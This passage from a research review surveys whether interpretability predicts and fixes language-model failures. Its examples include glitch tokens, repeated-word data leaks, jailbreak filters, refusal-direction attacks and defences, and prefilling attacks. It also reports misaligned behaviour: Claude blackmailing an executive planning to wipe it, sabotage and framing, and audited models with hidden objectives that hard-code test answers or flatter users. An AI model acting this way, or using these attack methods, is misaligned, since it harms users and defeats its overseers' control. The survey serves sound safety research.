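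In *Fishing for Magikarp*, Land and Bartolo (2024) used this explanation to search for faulty tokens. Every token has an embedding, a list of numbers that represents it at the network's input. In most models, training adjusts a token's input embedding only when the token appears in the text. Many developers also apply weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at each step, so the embedding of a token that never appears shrinks towards zero. An embedding unusually close to zero is therefore a sign of a faulty token.

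Some models use the same embeddings for reading tokens and for predicting them. In those models, training pushes all the tokens that are never the right prediction in a similar direction. Land and Bartolo average the embeddings of some tokens known to be unused, call the result *u*, and compute for every other embedding *e*

distance = 1 − (e · u) / (‖e‖ ‖u‖)

A small distance means the token resembles the unused ones. The researchers then prompted each model to repeat the most suspicious 2% of its tokens, and confirmed a token as faulty if the model always gave it a probability below 1%.

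A test of all 49,575 eligible tokens in the model OLMo v1.7, run to find out what this search missed, confirmed 191 as faulty. The search tested only the 993 most suspicious tokens and found 175 of the 191, or 92% of the faulty tokens with 2% of the tests. In the other models, the number of confirmed faulty tokens ranged from 6 in Jamba to 3,161 in Gemma 2B.

The explanation also applied to models whose weights Land and Bartolo could not see. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 shared much of their vocabulary with some open models, and every OpenAI model older than GPT-4o mishandled many of the problem tokens already found in those open models. Some candidate tokens also caused problems in Claude 2.1, but none did in the Claude 3 models, which seem to have used a new tokenizer.

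This is strong evidence that the explanation predicts new triggers, although the failure itself was already known. The check also measures only whether a model can repeat a token, and Land and Bartolo note that some tokens that pass still cause trouble in ordinary prompts.

### The repeated word

When asked to repeat one word over and over, some models eventually switch to unrelated text. In 2023, researchers found that this request could make ChatGPT reveal parts of its training data. In *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models*, Yona, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) traced the failure to how models treat the first token of a text.

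Language models direct a large share of their attention to the first token, apparently to absorb attention not needed elsewhere. This requires a model to identify which token is first. In Llama 2, attention heads in the first layer tend to attend to tokens other than the one they are processing. The first token has nothing before it, so it can attend only to itself, which gives it a distinctive activation. One or two neurons in an early layer make that activation very large, and later layers then attend heavily to the first token.

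Repetition makes this method fail because attention takes a weighted average over earlier tokens. If nearly all of them are the same word, the average is close to what that word would produce alone. For example, if a head attends equally to five introductory tokens and 1,000 copies of a word, the introduction contributes only 5/1,005 of the average, or about 0.5%. Yona and colleagues prove that as the number of copies grows, the activation of the last copy approaches that of the word on its own. The model therefore treats the copies as if each were the first token, and gives them far too much attention. Switching off the responsible neurons greatly reduced the abnormal activations for the first token and the copies.

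They then found that different heads in Llama 2's first layer handle different groups of tokens. This implied that a sequence of different tokens from one group should confuse the same head, even without exact repetition. Such sequences did produce the abnormal activations. A filter that blocks repeated words would not catch them, and someone who knew only that repetition causes the failure would have had little reason to try them.

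The evidence for this new class of triggers is weaker than the evidence for undertrained tokens. Yona and colleagues mainly showed that the activations were abnormal, and did not measure how often such text leads a model to reveal training data. How an abnormal activation leads to a leak is also unclear. The first-layer behaviour was specific to Llama 2, and even in that model some words could be repeated without causing the problem. When the researchers held the responsible neuron at an ordinary value, the failure stopped in their examples and scores on standard benchmarks changed by less than two points.

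### Failures built from image features

Researchers had made similar predictions about image models earlier. In *Activation Atlas* (2019), Carter and colleagues mapped the features that an image classifier relied on. One feature that supported "great white shark" looked like a baseball, perhaps because the stitching resembles teeth. The researchers predicted that adding a small picture of a baseball to a photograph of a grey whale would make the classifier answer "great white shark", and it did.

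Goh and colleagues (2021), in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, studied CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches pictures with text. They found neurons that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name, which suggested that writing in a picture could make CLIP misidentify the object shown. When they stuck a handwritten label reading "iPod" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as an iPod.

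Few people would have guessed either of the predicted failures from the models' ordinary mistakes. But both predictions depended on a researcher noticing a suggestive feature, so it is hard to know how often such predictions are wrong.

### Predicting errors on changed inputs

A better test is to make many predictions and count the misses. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tested whether knowing a model's mechanism helps predict which of its answers will be wrong when prompts change. They mainly used Llama 3 8B and chose tasks that earlier researchers had analysed. In one task, the model must say whether an item's price lies between two bounds. This requires intermediate results, such as whether the price is above the lower bound. A form of patching can locate where the model stores these results.

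Their main method, counterfactual simulation, checks whether the model still computes these results on a new prompt. It records the activation that should hold an intermediate result and inserts it into runs on *k* other prompts, all of which the model answers correctly. The known algorithm implies what each of those runs should now answer, so

score = runs that give the implied answer / k

If nine of ten runs give the implied answer, the model probably solved the new prompt in its usual way. If only a few do, that suggests it used a different method, which is more likely to produce a wrong answer.

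Huang and colleagues compared this with the model's own confidence and with a probe trained to predict correct answers. They scored each method by AUROC, which is how often it ranked a correct answer above an incorrect one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. The table gives the results for the price task before and after they changed the currency symbol.

| Method | Ordinary prompts | Changed currency |
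|---|---|---|
| Model's confidence | 0.793 | 0.631 |
| Probe on the last token of the prompt | 0.955 | 0.627 |
| Counterfactual simulation | 0.907 | 0.856 |

The probe was the best of the three methods on ordinary prompts, but it was no better than the model's confidence after a trivial change to the prompts. Across five tasks, counterfactual simulation did best on eight of ten such changes. It did worse where researchers knew only part of the mechanism. On an instruction-following task with lengthened prompts, one version of the confidence score reached 0.931, while counterfactual simulation reached 0.860.

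The method has to run the model on the new prompt before it can predict anything, so a red team can use it to flag answers that are probably wrong, but not to choose which prompts to try.

In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) made predictions without looking at the new inputs. They trained 270 small networks to classify strings of parentheses, using training data that fit two rules equally well. One rule accepts any string with equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses. The other also requires the parentheses to nest properly. The string ")(" satisfies only the first rule, because its parentheses do not nest.

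All the networks learned the training task almost perfectly, but they gave different answers on new strings like ")(". Some networks had an attention head that, on ordinary strings, tracked where closing parentheses outnumbered opening ones. These networks usually followed the nesting rule on the new strings too. A similar attention pattern predicted which of 79 small language models would apply the correct grammatical rule when turning complex English sentences into questions.

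But when Li and colleagues forced one type of head to attend equally to all earlier tokens, networks followed the nesting rule less often, as a simple causal explanation would imply. Doing the same to the more common type made networks follow the rule more often, so those heads interfered with applying the rule even though they indicated that a network had learned it.

This seems to conflict with the finding by Huang and colleagues that causal features predict best, probably because Huang and colleagues compared different inputs to one model, while Li and colleagues compared different models. Something that develops alongside a rule can show which networks learned the rule, even if it doesn't help them apply it. Someone investigating a single large model would find this hard to exploit. Li and colleagues could check their reading of the attention patterns against hundreds of similar networks,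 and they knew in advance which rules were possible. They also cite a more direct success by Gurnee and colleagues (2026), who used a language model's attention patterns on a counting task to propose a specific way to make the model fail.

### CHIVE's experiments on everyday behaviour

Behaviour in ordinary use has no short list of candidate rules. CHIVE, the pipeline behind the example of the renamed parameters, finds unexpected behaviour in such settings and tests possible causes. Karvonen and colleagues designed it to work in four steps:

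1. Sample 30 replies to each of several thousand prompts or more, taken mostly from real conversations with chatbots.
2. Have a language model read the replies and flag unexpected behaviour that occurs in at least 30% of them. It also writes a yes-or-no question that a separate model will use to measure the behaviour throughout.
3. Have an agent run 5 to 15 experiments, each of which edits the prompt, samples new replies and measures how the behaviour rate changes.
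4. Have a judge model score how well the experiments support the agent's explanation.

In the random-number case, renaming both parameters had almost eliminated the error, and further edits made the explanation more precise. The model still made the error 17% of the time when the agent replaced only "max", and 7% when it replaced only "min", so the two names mattered mainly together. When the parameters were renamed "upper" and "lower", the model made the error 57% of the time. Removing the surrounding code made little difference, and adding a comment that explained what the parameters did lowered the rate only from 87% to 73%.

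An explanation like this may be partly wrong, so Karvonen and colleagues turn individual experiments into true and false claims about the effect of an edit, rather than treat the explanation as the correct answer. They discard any edit that changed the behaviour rate by between 15 and 50 percentage points. Excluding these edits matters because the difference between two rates near 50%, each measured on 30 replies, has a standard error of about 13 points. The false claims come from hypotheses the agent chose to test, so they are not obviously implausible.

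They also removed claims that had vague mechanisms, relied on edits that changed several things at once, or had results that did not recur. This left 1,294 of 4,433 claims for Gemma-3-27B. A complete investigation cost about $2 in fees for the investigating model.

### No gain from reading activations

Karvonen and colleagues then tested whether interpretability tools help predict these results. Claude Opus 4.8 read a transcript and a claim, and estimated the probability that the claim was true. In other runs, it could make up to five calls to an activation oracle, an NLA or an SAE with written labels for its latents. They repeated the test with GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The table gives the models' AUROC on the claims about Gemma.

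| Information available | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.819 | 0.793 | 0.814 |
| Transcript and activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.784 | 0.810 |
| Transcript and NLA | 0.812 | 0.654 | 0.808 |
| Transcript and SAE | 0.809 | 0.746 | 0.812 |

No tool improved any predictor, and two tools made Gemini's predictions clearly worse. The result was the same for a second target model, Qwen3-8B, with and without a written chain of thought. Allowing more tool calls did not help, and neither did having Claude Fable 5 tune the prompts and settings overnight.

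The tools changed Opus's answer on 8 to 16% of claims, mostly towards predicting that an edit would have no effect. With the NLA, accuracy rose from 74% to 81% on false claims but fell from 73% to 63% on true ones.

In one case where the NLA helped, Gemma had recommended a model that cannot write text as the best choice for a chatbot. The proposed edit reminded it that a chatbot must reply in natural language. None of the NLA's descriptions mentioned the difference between models that can and can't write text, so Opus correctly predicted that the reminder would not help. In another case, Gemma filled in the name of a streamer on Twitch, a video site, when the user had not given one. It had copied the name from a default setting elsewhere in the prompt. The NLA's descriptions mentioned famous streamers, and Opus wrongly concluded from them that the default did not matter.

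The tools' outputs almost never included a statement that the edited feature caused the behaviour, but weaker hints were more common. A judge found at least one supporting hint in the NLA's output for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones. Adding this information to the transcript-only predictions raised the AUROC by 0.001, so the hints mostly repeated what a reader could already infer from the transcript.

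Some researchers think these tools are better at suggesting hypotheses than at choosing between them. Karvonen and colleagues tested this view on four case studies published by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, including the English prompt that drew a Russian reply. They described each behaviour to Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.5, both trained before the case studies appeared, and asked for five possible causes. In every case, the cause that the NLA had revealed was among the first three guesses in at least 60% of attempts. The people who wrote the descriptions knew the answers, which may have made guessing easier, but the result still weakens the case for using the tools to suggest hypotheses.

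The experiments were more useful as training data. Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-397B on tens of thousands of claims about their own behaviour. On new investigations, both models predicted the effects of edits about as well as Opus did from the transcript. They also got better at predicting whether removing a planted hint would change an answer, which they had not been trained to do. A Llama model trained on the same claims about Qwen3-8B predicted Qwen3-8B's behaviour equally well, so the ability did not seem to come from special access to their own workings. Training the models to write open-ended explanations worked less well. Those explanations helped weak readers predict behaviour but misled strong ones, because they were specific, confident and often wrong.

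### How far the negative result extends

Karvonen and colleagues allowed the tools only to read activations. A predictor that could edit the prompt would run the experiment it was supposed to predict, and one that could patch or steer the model could approximate that experiment. The result is therefore not evidence against patching or steering. No one knows the highest score a reading tool could reach, either, since some effects may be unpredictable without an experiment.

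The test also favours the transcript because it includes only causes that an investigator can edit in the prompt. In a commentary published with *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*, one of the researchers writes that he expects interpretability to help more in other cases, such as when a model behaves well only because it privately suspects a test, or when its answers have flaws too subtle for people to notice. A reader suggested another reason for the failure. Some of the behaviours may be simple habits learned from the training data, which would leave little reasoning for a tool to detect. For example, Qwen3-8B chose one television show in 30 of 30 replies when the show was first in a list, and in 4 of 30 when it was last.

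These are good reasons not to extend the result to every use of the tools, but the harder cases are also those where nobody can check a tool's output. Karvonen and colleagues apply this to Anthropic's system cards, the safety reports that accompany its models. A system card may state that a model viewed a bypass of its permissions as legitimate. This is reassuring only if the model would have held back had it viewed the bypass as illegitimate, which is a prediction about a changed situation. The researchers recommend treating such causal claims as suggestive until an experiment supports them.

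### Hidden behaviours in auditing games

The tools in the CHIVE test had done better in auditing games, in which one group trains a model to have a hidden behaviour and another tries to discover it. These games are closer to finding a new kind of failure, because the investigators start without a transcript of the behaviour. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) gave four teams a model that had a hidden tendency to exploit errors in the system that scored its answers. Three teams discovered it, using SAEs, behavioural tests and searches of the training data.

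Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made the game repeatable in *AuditBench* by replacing the human teams with an agent. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's interests, and taught them not to confess. Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model, then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. When it could only chat with the model, one of its guesses was right in 35.5% of runs.

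How much the internal tools helped depended on how the target was trained. Tools that read or steered activations raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% for models that had learned their behaviour from written descriptions and received the weaker training against confessing. They made almost no difference for models that had learned from example conversations and received the same weaker training. With stronger training against confessing, they lowered success by three to four percentage points for both groups. The best results, between 52% and 58%, came from tools with no access to the target's internals. These tools used another model to write many varied prompts, for instance by having the target continue plain text outside the chat format.

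Karvonen and colleagues say the earlier games showed clear benefits from internal tools, but *AuditBench* supports this only for some models. In one favourable case, the target model was sceptical of AI regulation. The agent discovered this in 1 of 16 runs by chatting, 8 of 16 with an SAE and 14 of 16 with an activation oracle. A tool without access to the model's internals did slightly better, at 15 of 16.

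Karvonen and colleagues think that when the internal tools help, it is because narrow training leaves conspicuous traces. If the tools repeatedly find signs of AI regulation in a model's activations when nobody has mentioned it, an investigator has an obvious lead. In ordinary failures, the cause is usually one of many features already visible in the prompt. A tool that reports those features adds little, because the investigator needs to know which one matters.

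An investigator may miss a failure even when a tool provides a good lead. One model in *AuditBench* wrote programs that passed tests by hard-coding the expected answers. An SAE showed latents related to the input and output formats of programming contests, but the investigating agent asked general questions about coding and missed the behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that a tool can provide relevant evidence without helping its user succeed, so they recommend testing the tool and the investigator together.

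### What the successful predictions have in common

The explanations of undertrained tokens and repeated words both identified a property that researchers could check across the whole vocabulary. Land and Bartolo could rank every token by its embedding before prompting the model with any of them. Yona and colleagues could group tokens by the attention head that handled them. By contrast, an NLA describes activations from a particular run, and LOCA lists the changes that would undo a particular jailbreak, so neither provides a way to choose the next prompt.

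Both explanations also relied on how the network works, not just on what it computed in one run. They used the facts that training leaves unused embeddings undeveloped and that attention averages over earlier tokens. The two successes fit Karvonen and colleagues' suggestion that activations may not contain enough information about causes, and that recovering it may require studying a model's weights or circuits.

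A less encouraging possible explanation for these results is that both failures were unusually simple. Both begin with individual tokens or in the first few layers, and each has a cause that applies in much the same way across many prompts. By contrast, whether a model answers a villain's harmful request may depend on the whole conversation and on many components that can compensate for one another. *Jailbroken* made successful predictions about such failures from two broad causes, but its combined attack came from studying inputs and training rather than the network itself.

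Researchers could separate these possibilities by applying a network-level explanation to a more complex failure and comparing its predictions with those of a rival method. Land and Bartolo's results for OLMo provide a simple version of this comparison. Tokens chosen at random would have been faulty 0.4% of the time, while those chosen using their ranking were faulty 17.6% of the time, about 46 times as often. For the role-play jailbreak, one team could use its explanation to choose 100 untested formats, while another chose 100 after reading only the transcripts. If both teams found the same number of new failures, the explanation would have added nothing to the search.

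## Whether explanations lead to better fixes than training on the failures

An explanation that predicts no new failures can still be useful if it shows a developer what to change. But developers can also fix a model without explaining its failures. In an example-based fix, they train the model, or a filter in front of it, on the failures a red team found or close variants. In an explanation-guided fix, they change what they think caused the failures. For the role-play jailbreak, an example-based fix could be training on a few hundred role-play prompts paired with refusals. If the investigator believes that safety training contained too little fiction, the explanation-guided fix would be to add to that training harmful requests in many fictional forms, along with requests for harmless fiction that the model should still write.

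### A fair comparison

A fair comparison between a fix based on an explanation and one based on training on the failures gives both the same amount of data and compute, because almost any extra safety training helps a little. *Where RL Breaks* (2026) has a good design for this, although it studies failures of reinforcement learning rather than red-team failures. The researchers found short word sequences that were common where training went wrong, retrieved text containing them from the model's original training data, and trained the model further on that text. They then repeated the reinforcement learning with identical settings. A control model went through the same process with the same budget, but with text retrieved by neutral queries. The model trained on text containing the sequences reached higher accuracy than the control, so the difference came from the choice of text.

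Without a control like this, a repair can look much more specific than it is. In *When Repair Accuracy Misleads* (2026), researchers trained a model that answers questions about images on its own failures, and its accuracy on held-out failures rose from 10% to 82.8%. But training on randomly chosen pairs of examples raised it to 73.4%, so selecting the failures accounted for only about 9 of the 73 points gained. A text-only baseline also came within 9.6 points, which means much of the apparent repair consisted of learning cues in the wording. Selection also inflates the results, since the untrained model passed 25.1% of the failed pairs once the researchers had rephrased them.

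The failures held out for testing should be of a different kind from those used to make the fix, since an example-based fix trained on villain prompts will probably also stop pirate prompts. The test should also let an attacker adapt to the repaired model.

Finally, the comparison has to include each fix's side effects. Suppose one request in 10,000 is an attack, and a fix lowers the success rate of attacks from 20% to 2% but makes the model refuse an extra 1% of harmless requests. Out of a million requests, 100 are attacks, so the fix prevents 18 harmful answers and causes about 10,000 wrongful refusals. That may be worthwhile if the harm is severe enough, but the attack success rate alone doesn't measure the wrongful refusals.

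### What training on examples achieves

Example-based fixes can work very quickly. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, took one successful example of each of six jailbreak strategies. Another model wrote 1,000 imitations per strategy, each aimed at some other harmful request. The researchers then trained Llama Guard 2, a filter that screens prompts before the main model answers, on the imitations and on harmless queries. Averaged over three protected models, the success rate fell by 99.6% for new attacks using the same strategies and by 93.6% for modified strategies, such as a different encoding.

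The filter refused only slightly more harmless queries than before. The real increase may be larger, because the harmless queries used for training and testing came from the same collection of ChatGPT conversations. Peng and colleagues also had a model write text patterns that match known attacks. These worked almost as well on familiar strategies, but their effectiveness dropped more on modified ones. Generating more imitations helped the trained filter much more than using a better model to write them.

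No one had to know why any of the six strategies worked. But the modified attacks were variants of those strategies, so the experiment does not show how the filter would handle a new kind of attack. The protected model was also unchanged, so an attack that got past the filter could have exploited the same weaknesses as before.

Training on examples can also repair the model itself. Wang and colleagues, who traced emergent misalignment to persona latents, took a GPT-4o that had become broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on 6,000 examples of insecure code. Training it on 120 examples of secure code reduced misalignment to 0.1%, a single ambiguous answer. Training it instead on correct health advice, which is unrelated to code, reduced misalignment to 0.5% in the same number of steps.

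The repair was less complete on a broader set of tests, where some kinds of misbehaviour had not returned to their original level after 180 steps. The model retrained on health advice also wrote insecure code more often than the one retrained on secure code. Good examples from an unrelated subject therefore reduced the general misalignment more than they reduced the original habit of writing insecure code. The persona explanation fits this result, since good advice on any subject should weaken a malicious persona, but the researchers did not need the latents to choose the data. Wang and colleagues caution that other kinds of misalignment may be harder to reverse. This misalignment was probably unusually easy to undo because it came from a brief fine-tuning run on narrow data.

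KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go, shows what can happen when an attacker adapts. It plays far better than any human, but researchers had trained an adversary that could beat it by luring it into forming a ring-shaped group of stones and capturing the group. After KataGo's developer added positions from this attack to its training, it never lost to the original adversary. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?*, then trained the adversary further against the improved KataGo, using 8% of the compute used for the defence. The adversary's win rate rose from 0% to 92% with only a slight variation on its old strategy.

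They also alternated attack and defence for nine rounds. The final defender could beat the adversaries from earlier rounds, but a new adversary trained with less than 5% of the defender's compute won 81% of its games, again using a ring. The variations look trivial to people, and a novice can learn to defend against them from a short explanation, but KataGo did not learn the general idea from its many examples.

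An explanation did not lead to a fix for KataGo either. Tseng and colleagues considered whether KataGo was vulnerable to ring attacks because of its convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small local patches. They trained the first professional-level Go program based on a different design, the vision transformer, and ring attacks beat it too. They now suspect that the cause is training a program only against copies of itself. The architecture explanation was plausible, but a developer who had trusted it without testing it would have rebuilt the program without removing the weakness.

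### Teaching reasons instead of near-copies

Anthropic could either train on the failures or base a fix on an explanation of them when it tried to stop Claude from blackmailing the executive who planned to wipe it. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) describes three possible causes. Safety training might have accidentally rewarded such behaviour, other training might have generalized badly, or safety training might not have covered such situations, so the model fell back on habits from pretraining, including those learned from stories about rogue AIs.

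The evidence favours the explanation that Claude 4's safety training left a gap. Almost all of that training consisted of ordinary chats, while the blackmail scenario has the model acting as an agent with tools. Misalignment was higher when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, as if the model were playing another character. Training on fictional stories about well-behaved AIs reduced misalignment, even though the stories were not about blackmail. Further reinforcement learning also reduced it, which counts against the idea that reinforcement learning caused the problem. When the researchers added unused tools and more varied instructions to chat-based safety exercises, the model improved faster on the tests. This explanation came entirely from training experiments, without any examination of the model's internals.

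To compare fixes, researchers fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on several data sets and measured how often each resulting model blackmailed someone, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime.

| Training data | Approximate size | Average misalignment rate |
|---|---|---|
| No additional training | – | 22% |
| Near-copies of the tests, with good behaviour | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Near-copies in which the model also gives ethical reasons | 30 million tokens | 3% |
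| A larger set of near-copies with reasons | 85 million tokens | 1% |
| Advice to users facing ethical dilemmas | 3 million tokens | 1% |

The model behaved well in all of the roughly 10,000 transcripts in the first near-copy set, but training on them helped only a little. To get the version with reasons, the researchers gave the model extra instructions about ethics while it wrote its responses, then deleted those instructions before training. Limiting every set to 8,000 transcripts gave similar results, so the improvement from 15% to 3% did not depend on the amount of data. These results are good evidence that the reasons mattered, although the extra instructions may have improved the responses in other ways.

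The advice set differs more from the tests, because the user faces the dilemma and the model only discusses it. With about 1/28 as many tokens, it matched the largest near-copy set on the tests and did better on a broader automated assessment. Kutasov and colleagues had used near-copies in training Claude Sonnet 4.5, which then almost never blackmailed anyone. But in situations unlike its training, it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5. Training on near-copies can therefore make a test misleading, because it can remove the behavior the test measures while leaving much of the underlying problem.

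It is less clear that the change of subject made the advice set better, because Claude had also rewritten that set's responses to fit its constitution, Anthropic's document on how Claude should behave. Without this additional step, the misalignment rate was 19%, barely below the original model's. Rewriting the near-copies the same way would show how much of the advantage came from the subject and how much from the quality of the responses.

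Kutasov and colleagues think it is sensible to train directly on examples of a narrow problem, such as susceptibility to one jailbreak. They consider blackmail different because they see it as a sign of a broader failure. A developer therefore needs at least a rough explanation of a failure to decide which kind of fix to use.

### Training with the refusal direction removed

Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024) provide the most direct comparison for jailbreaks in *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training*. They found that four kinds of attack all shifted activations away from the refusal direction, and that restoring the usual value along that direction made the attacks much less successful. If attacks work by suppressing one direction, a developer could train the model to refuse without it.

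Their method, ReFAT, fine-tunes a model to refuse harmful requests while sometimes removing the refusal direction from its activations:

h′ = h − (h · r) r

Here *r* is the refusal direction, scaled to length one. The model has to learn to recognize harm from the remaining information. Because fine-tuning changes the network, the researchers recompute *r* every four training steps from 32 harmful and 32 harmless requests. After training, the model runs with nothing removed.

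The table compares ReFAT with ordinary refusal training on the same data and with three other methods. R2D2 is closest to training on failures because it keeps searching for successful adversarial suffixes and trains the model to refuse them. CAT and LAT search for disturbances to the model's embeddings or activations that make it most likely to comply, then train it to refuse despite them. The first three columns of results give the average success rate of the four attacks.

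| Training | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Gemma 7B | Forward / backward passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17% | 71% | 35% | 0 / 0 |
| Ordinary refusal training | 17% | 42% | 26% | 1 / 1 |
| R2D2 | 12% | 27% | – | 2,566 / 6 |
| CAT | 9% | 27% | 12% | 11 / 11 |
| LAT | 9% | – | – | 11 / 11 |
| ReFAT | 8% | 18% | 9% | 1.5 / 1 |

With the same data and only slightly more compute, ReFAT clearly did better than ordinary refusal training. It also did better than R2D2 against the type of suffix attack that R2D2 trains on. On Llama, those attacks succeeded 13.3% of the time after ReFAT and 22.5% after R2D2. R2D2 also had a larger side effect. Mistral answered 92.4% of harmless requests that merely sound risky before either method, 88.4% after ReFAT, and 80% after R2D2.

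The comparison with refusal training overstates how much knowing the direction helped. CAT and LAT use no explanation of how jailbreaks work, yet they did almost as well as ReFAT on Llama. Much of the benefit seems to come from training a model to refuse while something disturbs its internal state. The explanation identified which disturbance to use, which avoided a compute-intensive search and cut the number of passes to about a tenth. ReFAT was also more effective than CAT on Mistral.

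ReFAT also did worse than ordinary refusal training when no one attacked the model. Llama gave harmful answers to 7.6% of requests after ReFAT, compared with 4.9% after ordinary refusal training. Several of the suffixes that still worked made the model reply in Italian or in slang. Yu and colleagues had computed the refusal direction mostly from standard English, and they suggest using more varied requests. The automated attacks searched for new prompts against each model, which made them a harder test than replaying old jailbreaks. But an attacker who knew about the defence might look for prompts that avoid the refusal direction, much as the Go adversaries adapted to KataGo.

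### Steering compared with selected data

For emergent misalignment, the comparison had the opposite result. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, looked for safeguards that a company could use when customers fine-tune its models. A good safeguard should prevent broad misalignment while still letting the model learn the customer's task.

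One candidate was preventive steering. The researchers computed an "evil" direction as the difference between a model's average activations when it was instructed to be evil and when it was instructed to be helpful. To protect the model, they added this direction during fine-tuning and stopped adding it afterward. If the added direction already supplies the malice that fits the bad examples, training is less likely to build it into the weights.

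The main rival was to mix good examples into the customer's data. Random good examples helped only moderately and made some answers incoherent. The researchers therefore chose examples that a misaligned model would find unlikely, using the score

score = (L_misaligned − L_aligned) / (L_aligned + ε)

*L* is the average loss per token on the example's answer, and the small constant *ε* keeps answers with an unusually low loss from dominating. For instance, an answer with a loss of 2 under the misaligned models and 1 under the aligned one scores about 1, while an answer with losses of 1.1 and 1 scores about 0.1. The researchers removed the many refusals among the highest-scoring examples because they led to incoherent answers to general questions.

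The selected examples gave the best results overall. Preventive steering was excellent at stopping emergent misalignment in ordinary fine-tuning and kept answers coherent. But it interfered with learning, and in reinforcement learning it could stop the model from learning the task at all. In the researchers' summary ratings, it scored no better than a training instruction telling the model to be evil, although the instruction worked less well on the smaller of two models.

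In this direct comparison, choosing data worked better than intervening on activations. But the better method involved more than training on failures. To choose the examples, Kaczér and colleagues had to deliberately train misaligned models and compare them with an aligned one, which is a form of diagnosis even though it uses only the models' outputs.

Concept ablation fine-tuning, which Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, makes the opposite change to activations. The developer identifies directions that represent unwanted concepts and removes them throughout fine-tuning, so that the model cannot use those concepts to fit the new data. ReFAT also removes a direction during training, but that direction is useful, and the aim is to make the model depend on it less. Concept ablation was not among the five methods Kaczér and colleagues compared, so their result does not show whether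 it would do better than selected data.

### When the right examples are missing

An explanation should be most valuable when a developer cannot get examples that separate good behaviour from bad. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) created such a case in *Sparse Feature Circuits* with short professional biographies. They trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses, using data in which every professor was a man and every nurse was a woman. The classifier could get every example right by using gender alone, so further training on that data would not correct it.

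The SHIFT method used attribution to find 67 SAE latents that contributed to the classifier's answers. A person looked at the text on which each latent was active, judged that 55 had nothing to do with profession, and removed them. The researchers then tested the classifier on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses.

| Classifier | Overall accuracy | Accuracy on the worst group |
|---|---|---|
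| Original | 61.9% | 24.4% |
| Rival method that also needs no balanced data | 83.3% | 67.7% |
| After SHIFT | 88.5% | 76.0% |
| After SHIFT and retraining on the original data | 93.1% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 91.9% |

Training on balanced examples was still slightly better for the worst group, but SHIFT came close without using any. When the researchers used the balanced data instead of the person's judgement to choose the 55 latents that contributed most to predicting gender, overall accuracy was the same as with SHIFT, but accuracy on the worst group was only 62.9%.

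The experiment was favourable to the method in other ways. The classifier was built on a model with only 70 million parameters, and a person can easily recognize a latent for gendered words. It would be much harder to decide which latents are irrelevant to refusing a harmful request. Red-teamers also start with examples of the failure, so they can usually train on them. Their situation is closer to the biographies experiment when all the examples are of one kind. If every failure involves a villain, for instance, the model could fit the data by becoming wary of either villains or harmful requests in fiction.

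### Making safety training deeper

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, based a fix on where in a reply the effects of safety training appear. The probability of a harmful reply is

P(harmful reply) = P(harmful opening) × P(rest of the reply, given that opening)

Safety training can make harmful replies rare by reducing only the probability that the model starts one. Suppose a model produces a harmful opening 0.1% of the time but would continue from it 90% of the time. Ordinary testing would find harmful replies in only 0.09% of samples, but an attacker who can supply the opening would succeed 90% of the time.

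Qi and colleagues found that safety-trained models differed from their base models mainly in the first few tokens of a reply. The base version of Llama 2 7B, which has no safety training, gave harmful answers to 68.6% of harmful requests, but just starting its reply with an apology and a refusal lowered this to 2.1%. These measurements use the probabilities of output tokens, so the explanation did not require reading activations.

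The fix was to fine-tune the safety-trained Llama 2 on 256 examples in which a reply begins harmfully and then switches to a refusal. The refusal came immediately in half of the training cases and after 1 to 100 harmful tokens in the rest. The researchers also trained on ordinary instructions to preserve the model's other behaviour.

| Attack | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|
| Supplying the first 5 tokens of the reply | 42.1% | 2.8% |
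| Supplying the first 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Optimized suffix, first set of requests | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Optimized suffix, second set of requests | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| Changing the sampling settings, first set of requests | 54.9% | 11.3% |

The fix hardly changed the model's general usefulness. Its answers were preferred to a reference model's 49.5% of the time, compared with 51.8% before. The fix also protected against attacks that use suffixes or sampling settings, which did not appear in the training examples. The explanation predicts this, because those attacks also work by getting the model past its usual opening.

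The only baseline was the original model. Half the training cases were ordinary refusals, so more refusal training could explain some of the improvement. A control with 256 immediate refusals would have shown how much switching to a refusal mid-reply contributed. Refusal training alone would probably help least against attacks that supply the start of the reply, which the training examples imitated most closely. Deliberate fine-tuning on harmful data could still undo the protection.

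The same explanation led to a fix for harmful fine-tuning, which was tested with a better comparison. If safety depends on the first few tokens, a developer might preserve it by limiting how much fine-tuning can change them. After ordinary fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples, attacks on Llama 2 succeeded 88.9% of the time. When the researchers used the same data but strongly constrained the first five tokens, the rate was 4.6%. The constraint somewhat reduced performance on harmless tasks. Accuracy on maths problems after fine-tuning was 37.4% with the constraint and 41.7% without it.

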